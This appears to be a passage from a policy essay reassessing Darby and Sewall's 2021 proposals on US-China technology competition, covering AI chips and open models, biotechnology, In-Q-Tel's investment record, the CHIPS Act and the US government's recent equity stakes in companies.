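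Chips have turned out to be the tighter constraint. At a Shanghai conference in 2026, practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind leading foreign chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Chinese developers therefore still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad.

Darby and Sewall did not foresee that Chinese companies would give away so much of their best work. Most Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Luong (2026) reported in *Two Loops*, written for a commission that advises Congress on China, that by March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 variants of Qwen, more than of any other model family on the sharing site Hugging Face. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, sees this as an attempt to win influence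 through cheap models that many countries adopt.

That resembles the essay's account of exported infrastructure, but an open model gives Beijing much less direct control than a phone network that Chinese engineers maintain. A company that runs the model on its own computers does not have to send any data to China, and the Chinese developer cannot switch the model off. The model could still carry hidden flaws or political bias, and its users may grow attached to Chinese tools.

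It is also unclear how far Beijing directed the change. Luong treats openness as a national strategy, and Chinese plans do encourage it. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers began copying open language-model projects much more often around the time of new American restrictions, especially those on chips. The timing suggests that Chinese developers were also adapting to outside pressure, though it does not prove that the restrictions caused the increase. Lab leaders told Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to close their models, even though Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones.

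### Biotechnology and foreigners' DNA

Darby and Sewall wrote that China had not yet caught up with the United States in biotechnology. The gap has since narrowed. Kennedy counts pharmaceuticals among China's successes, and attributes much of the progress to how readily companies in this international industry share technology. Sullivan worries that American biotechnology companies have moved too much of their contract research to China, and he expects Beijing to try to repeat in biotechnology the success it had with batteries.

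The essay is weaker on what China might do with biological data. BGI, a Chinese gene-sequencing company, had started building some 50 laboratories abroad to help governments test for covid-19. Darby and Sewall note that BGI also runs China's national gene library and that China has forcibly collected DNA from Tibetans and Uighurs. They call it "conceivable" that foreigners' data "might end up" in the library. They infer this from motive and opportunity, and show no case of it happening.

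Five months later, in July 2021, Reuters reported that the gene library held data from BGI's prenatal tests, including some from women outside China. BGI denied giving the authorities prenatal test data for national security purposes. The report made Darby and Sewall's suspicion more plausible, but it did not concern the covid laboratories.

They also suggest that Beijing could embrace dangerous genetic research, and cite He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genes of twin babies. But China punished him, as they acknowledge. Weeks after the essay came out, an amendment to China's criminal law took effect that made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. The law might not be enforced, but the one case the essay cites counts against its conclusion.

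### Does it matter who invents first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether leading in invention matters as much as the US and Chinese governments think. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) argues that countries gain lasting power from diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy. He does not mention Darby and Sewall, but his examples of the school of thought he is answering include the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Darby sat.

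His argument rests on technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity only after many industries have reorganized around them. That takes decades and large numbers of competent engineers. Before the First World War the United States did not make the most sophisticated machinery, but by 1907 its factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German ones. The Soviet Union, by contrast, led the world in R&D as a share of national output by 1970, but it was poor at getting new technology into ordinary factories, and its productivity growth slowed.

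Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, places China nearer the Soviet case. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, a shorter version of the argument from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, gives his main evidence. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to digital technology, 67 places behind the United States. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. These indicators are rather crude, and they predate the spread of generative AI, since the index dates from 2017 and the university count from 2020–21.

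If Ding is right, the R&D forecast and the paper counts matter less than Darby and Sewall assume. His argument does less to weaken their concern about exports, because selling phone networks to dozens of countries is a form of diffusion.

The idea had gained ground by 2026. In a South China Morning Post interview that year, *China vs. USA*, Ding contrasted a "diffusion marathon" with the sprint towards superhuman AI that he thought American security officials had in mind, and he quoted Sullivan as an example. A few months later, Sullivan rejected the image of a race to a finish line and cited Ding on the importance of adoption.

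It is harder to say whether China still lags. China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people in China, 42.8% of the population, had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025. It compares this with 54.6% of working-age adults in the United States and concludes that China is behind. But the Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, including children and pensioners, so the real gap could be much smaller or absent. The Wire China points out that users of Chinese models are also difficult to count, because people can download and adapt the open ones.

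The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to work in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The economist Martin Chorzempa doubts that China's lead is as large as many people assume, according to the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026). Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, are more pessimistic about China. They argue that weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices would limit what companies gain from producing more efficiently.

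Beijing has at least accepted Ding's premise. Its AI Plus plan puts adoption ahead of building superhuman AI and aims for 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). Local officials can meet these targets by getting companies to install the software, whether or not it makes anyone more productive.

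## What did the authors propose, and what has Washington done since?

Darby and Sewall first ask officials to broaden their idea of the national interest. A paralysed 5G network or reckless genetic engineering would count as a security threat, and cleaner energy or better health care as a gain. Officials would then carry out the net assessment, and after that ask which technologies could solve several national problems at once. Darby and Sewall suggest microelectronics and biotechnology as long-term priorities, and 5G or work against disinformation as short-term ones. They do not say who would run the process, or how it would stop every agency from adding its preferred project to the list.

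They then turn to research that never leaves the laboratory. They want federal laboratories to have offices that look for commercial uses of their research, as many universities do. Federal law has required large laboratories to have such offices since the 1980s, so the problem is probably that the existing offices are weak. They also want shared research facilities, or "sandboxes", where companies, universities and government work together, modeled on Manufacturing USA, a network that Congress established in 2014. The government would also build national data sets for AI and medical research, with better privacy protection for the people whose data is used.

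The largest sums would go to two investment funds. The early-stage fund would put $100 million to $500 million a year into young companies, following In-Q-Tel's model. The late-stage fund would put $1 billion to $5 billion a year into companies ready to expand. It could be an independent non-profit or an arm of the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that invests in projects abroad. Both funds would encourage "sidecar" investments, in which private investors buy into the same companies as the government and share any profit.

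Darby and Sewall observe that federal agencies are rarely the first to buy advanced technology, but they propose nothing to change that. This is a gap in their plan, because a startup with plenty of capital can still fail if nobody buys its product.

### Grants and equity stakes

Most federal money for young technology companies comes as grants. Darby and Sewall object that taxpayers then pay for the failures and get no share of the successes.

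Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government puts $1 million into each of twenty startups, $20 million in all, and each startup is worth $10 million once it has the money. The government owns nothing if the money is a grant, but owns 10% of each company if the money buys shares. The table shows what the government gets back.

| Outcome | Grants | All the money buys shares | One-fifth of the money buys shares |
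|---|---|---|---|
| One startup sells for $300 million | $0 | $30 million | $6 million |
| Same sale, but new shares have halved the government's stake | $0 | $15 million | $3 million |
| No startup succeeds | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the best case, one success pays for all twenty investments, with $10 million left over. If every startup fails, the government loses $20 million whichever method it chose. The middle row is a common outcome because later funding rounds shrink early investors' stakes. The table also leaves out the cost of valuing and managing the shares, and the taxes a successful company pays even if its early funding was a grant.

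In *The Shareholder State*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Crebo-Rediker (2026) recommends grants rather than equity for research, feasibility studies and shared infrastructure, whose benefits spread beyond one company. She thinks equity works better for a company that has promising technology but cannot safely borrow more before its revenue arrives. A grant to such a company may give too much value to its existing shareholders.

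In-Q-Tel's own deals look most like the last column. *In-Q-Tel*, a law journal article (John Reinert, 2013), reported that only about 15–20% of the money in a typical deal bought shares. The rest paid for licences and for adapting the product to the CIA's needs. A 2024 In-Q-Tel presentation similarly lists equity investments of $250,000 to $500,000, and deals that include development work of up to $3 million. The agency gets a product it can use, which may be worth more to it than the shares. But spending so little on shares makes In-Q-Tel an odd model for a fund meant to give taxpayers a large share of the profits.

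### In-Q-Tel's record and its critics

In-Q-Tel has helped launch more than 800 companies. German estimated from its tax filings that it had invested at least $1.8 billion by 2025. It had backed 32 companies, far more than any other fund, in the 2025 NatSec 100, an index of fast-growing defence startups.

One of its better examples is Bounce Imaging, which makes a throwable ball of cameras that lets soldiers and police see into a room before they enter. The company had sales of about $1 million a year before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, and expected $15 million in 2025. Few venture capitalists would pursue a market that small. In-Q-Tel considers such a deal a success if an agency tests the product and keeps using it, whether or not the shares make money.

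There is little independent evidence on how often this happens. A panel of business executives reviewed the firm in 2001, when it was two years old, and recommended a full assessment by July 2004. According to Reinert, the CIA renewed the firm's charter without one, and nobody had carried one out by 2013. Gilman Louie claimed a cumulative return of 26% up to late 2005, but the firm does not regularly publish its results.

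Conflicts of interest are the best-documented problem. In 2016 the Wall Street Journal found at least 17 investments in companies with a financial link to an In-Q-Tel trustee, according to an extract on the military news site SOFREP. In three cases the trustee sat on the company's board. One of these companies was Forterra, a virtual reality startup whose products had little commercial appeal. In-Q-Tel funded it in 2007 after a man on both boards recommended it, and it later made tools useful to the military. Szoldra also noted in *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups* that nearly half of the 11 trustees had ties to companies the firm had funded.

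The usual reply is that people who understand startups tend to have money in them. Intel Today's *One Year Ago — In-Q-Tel* (2017) cites the law professor Ronald Gilson, who said In-Q-Tel needed expert advice while trying to avoid overly cosy financial ties. Trustees can declare their interests and stay out of a decision, but outsiders cannot check this when the investment is secret.

The maker of a communicator that clips onto a tooth told German that he could not name his customers. Protecting customers is a good reason to withhold their names, but a poor reason to withhold the total that In-Q-Tel has spent. A public fund for biotechnology or chips would have much less to conceal.

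Critics also worry that politicians would choose the companies. In-Q-Tel's independence is meant to prevent this. The CIA has no formal veto, but the Journal found that the firm consulted the agency on almost all its investment decisions. Such consultation is fairly harmless when the agency is the customer and knows what it needs. A national fund would have no single customer, and the officials it consulted would answer to politicians who want factories in their own districts.

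Public money may also displace private money. In-Q-Tel has said that commercial investors usually put in about $40 for every dollar it invests. An investor at the venture firm General Catalyst told German that In-Q-Tel's demanding technical checks reassure other funds. But the high ratio could also mean that In-Q-Tel joins companies that would have raised the money anyway. In-Q-Tel's *Compass Investing*, which describes the programme that Sewall leads for neglected technologies, claims a ratio of roughly ten to one. One would expect a lower ratio if private money really is scarcer in those fields.

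Reinert wanted In-Q-Tel to stop buying shares and use only licences and development contracts. He feared that owning shares would draw the CIA into foreign disputes. After In-Q-Tel invested in a data company in 2006, for instance, Ontario investigated whether the CIA could see Canadian patients' medical records and found no snooping. In-Q-Tel defends buying shares by arguing that an investor hears about a company's troubles early, while a customer is often the last to know.

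### Chips, strategy and allies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was the largest later measure on the issues the essay covered. It provided $39 billion to help companies build and equip chip factories and about $11 billion for chip research at the Commerce Department. Darby and Sewall had complained that Washington cared more about the supply of chips than about innovation, and the act still gave factories more than three times as much as it gave this research. Congress had authorized chip incentives and a national chip research centre on 1 January 2021, six weeks before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have inspired the basic idea.

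That centre was much like the microelectronics sandbox that Darby and Sewall wanted. The Biden administration chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it. In August 2025 the Trump administration reclaimed up to $7.4 billion meant for Natcast, which shows how easily a new administration can undo a facility that depends on its goodwill.

The act also gave legal backing to a new branch of the National Science Foundation that helps turn research into products. It authorized large increases in science spending, but Congress has to provide the money separately and mostly did not. For fiscal year 2024, the act authorized $15.6 billion for the foundation, but Congress provided about $9.1 billion. Progress on data was also slow. In February 2023, Tara O'Toole of In-Q-Tel was still calling for a federal system for biological data, according to the organization.

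Washington has produced several lists of priority technologies since 2021, but none is the short national list that Darby and Sewall described. The CHIPS and Science Act named ten key technology areas, and a White House list in 2024 named eighteen. The Defense Department cut its own list from fourteen to six in November 2025 and included biomanufacturing, but these are military priorities. In 2022 a group of senators proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would have compared American technology with that of rivals. This comparison would have been very close to the net assessment in the essay, but the bill did not pass in that Congress.

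Compass is the closest match to the early-stage investment that Darby and Sewall proposed. It invests $250,000 to $3 million at a time in startups working on engineering biology, energy security and new kinds of microelectronics. Its money comes from the proceeds of In-Q-Tel's earlier investments, so it is not the publicly funded expansion they asked for. The rest of In-Q-Tel is focusing more on military operations. Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) describes a shift to fewer, bigger investments in areas such as autonomous systems and military logistics. About a dozen of In-Q-Tel's roughly 180 staff left or lost their jobs.

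Later-stage companies have more sources of funding. The Defense Department created its Office of Strategic Capital in 2022, as RSN's *$10 Billion and Counting* notes, and the office has mostly offered loans. In 2025 it agreed to lend $620 million to Vulcan Elements, a startup that makes rare earth magnets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unusual government interventions into the private sector under Trump*. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would let the office buy shares, subject to conflict-of-interest reviews and a cap on the size of each stake, according to Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake*.

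Congress has also made the DFC more like the late-stage fund Darby and Sewall proposed. A law passed in December 2025 let it invest within the United States under the Defense Production Act and authorized a $5 billion equity fund, according to the newsletter moeonmargin's *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder* (2026). The fund is revolving, so profits can pay for new investments, as Darby and Sewall wanted. But $5 billion is its total size, while they wanted up to that amount every year. The resemblance also doesn't show that they influenced the law, since the Trump administration had already used the DFC for domestic lending during the pandemic in 2020.

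The United States and its allies have coordinated most on restrictions. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in limiting sales of chipmaking machines to China, which Darby and Sewall would call playing defence. Joint investment is newer and smaller. NATO members have a $1.2 billion innovation fund, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The State as Shareholder* (2026), but the United States has not invested in it. In CFR's *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, a discussion transcript, the State Department official Jacob Helberg describes setting up a fund for Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI.

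### The government as shareholder

The biggest change was that federal agencies began taking direct stakes in companies after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In July 2026, CFR's tracker *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counted 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion. By early November, Hillman, who wrote the tracker, had raised the count to 48 deals worth $30.3 billion.

The deal counts by agency do not add up to either total. In November, Commerce had 29 deals, Defense 13, the DFC six and Energy two, which makes 50. The July figures added up to 32. Counting two joint deals under two agencies each would explain both gaps. Vulcan Elements is probably one of them, because Commerce took $50 million of its shares and the Defense Department received warrants (rights to buy shares later).

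Other counts differ because no agency publishes an official list, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts companies instead of deals and leaves out the DFC.

Darby and Sewall's two funds would have invested at most about $10 billion between January 2025 and early November 2026. Washington's announced deals total three times that. Intel alone accounts for $8.9 billion, for which the government received 9.9% of the company in August 2025. That stake was worth about $41 billion by late October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

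Intel is a strong example for the essay's case against grants. The government had promised the company most of that money as grants, which would have given taxpayers no gain when its shares rose. The paper gain of about $32 billion is larger than the announced value of all 48 deals. But the government has not sold the shares, and their price fell by a third from its peak.

In 2018, Congress expressly allowed the DFC to buy minority stakes. The legal authority for many of the newer deals is less certain, and courts have hardly tested it. Several of these deals use money from the CHIPS and Science Act. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of that act, said Congress never intended it to give the government a large stake in Intel or any other major company, according to Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*.

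Some of the companies Washington has chosen to invest in fit the essay well. In July 2026 Commerce announced $874 million for seven semiconductor companies and required a minority stake from each. It had earlier agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking. This is the sort of slow, expensive hardware that Darby and Sewall thought investors avoided. The xLight deal also raises a familiar worry about connections. OMFIF's *Sovereign funds are becoming the new venture capitalists* (2025) describes xLight as the startup of Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, who had called for an American sovereign wealth fund a few months earlier.

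Other government investments are further from what the essay proposed. Nine of the first 16 deals in CFR's *How the Government Invests* were in critical minerals, and one later deal gave the government 35% of a company seeking oil business in Venezuela. CFR's summary of the main sectors does not mention biotechnology. In June 2026 Trump said Washington might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Shaping Tomorrow reports. Those stakes would give taxpayers a share of any profits, but they would not fill a funding gap, because these companies have had little trouble raising private money.

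The government has also attracted sidecar investment, which Shaping Tomorrow, citing CFR, puts at $4.75 billion by April 2026. Part of it came from ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state fund, rather than from the private investors Darby and Sewall had in mind.

The new portfolio departs furthest from the essay's plan on independence. Darby and Sewall favoured a non-profit that could hire professional investors and operate independently of the agencies. The current deals come from several departments whose leaders serve the president, and some of those departments also regulate or buy from the companies they part-own. Crebo-Rediker supports the experiment but complains that Washington is building the portfolio before it has rules for valuing, managing and eventually selling it. She also warns that companies without government backing may have to compete against companies that have it.

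### Later proposals

Sewall has kept arguing for a larger public role. In November 2023, two and a half years after the essay, she and Bowsher wrote *Amid Crises, Don't Neglect the War for Technology*. It called for a national vision to sustain American technological leadership, which they evidently did not think Washington had. Sewall also took part in Network 20/20's *A U.S. Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a discussion of Trump's proposal for a state-owned investment fund. The panel had to consider where the money would come from, because such funds usually invest a country's surplus and the United States runs large deficits.

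The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* suggests one way to finance a fund partly modelled on In-Q-Tel. Congress would provide the first money and could recover it once investments paid off. Federal employees could also choose to put some of their retirement savings into the fund, although risky startups are poorly suited to pensions.

The most developed recent proposal is Rafael Reif's *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants Congress to create a government corporation for technologies that need patient investors. It would choose critical technologies and support startups through their riskiest stages, such as building a prototype or a first factory. He does not mention Darby and Sewall, but his diagnosis of venture capital is nearly the same as theirs.

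Reif draws on The Engine, which MIT founded in 2016 to give difficult technologies money, laboratory space and time. One of its early companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has since raised $3 billion. He regards In-Q-Tel and other federal programmes as useful but piecemeal and too exposed to politics. Sublime Systems, for example, won an $87 million federal grant in 2024 to make lower-emission cement. The next administration cancelled the grant, and the company had to pause work on its first factory.

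Reif's corporation would have a board whose members serve fixed terms that do not follow the electoral cycle. This would protect it from political interference better than anything in the 2021 essay, though Congress could still cut its budget. He also criticizes the government's recent stakes in companies, because an agency that is both owner and regulator can favour the companies it owns or demand shares in return for approvals.

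Unlike Darby and Sewall, he addresses the lack of a customer. The corporation could arrange for the government to promise to buy a set amount of a product before the factory is built. That promise would reduce the risk to private investors and give the startup something to show a bank. But the government might still have to buy the product if it turned out to be poor or overpriced.
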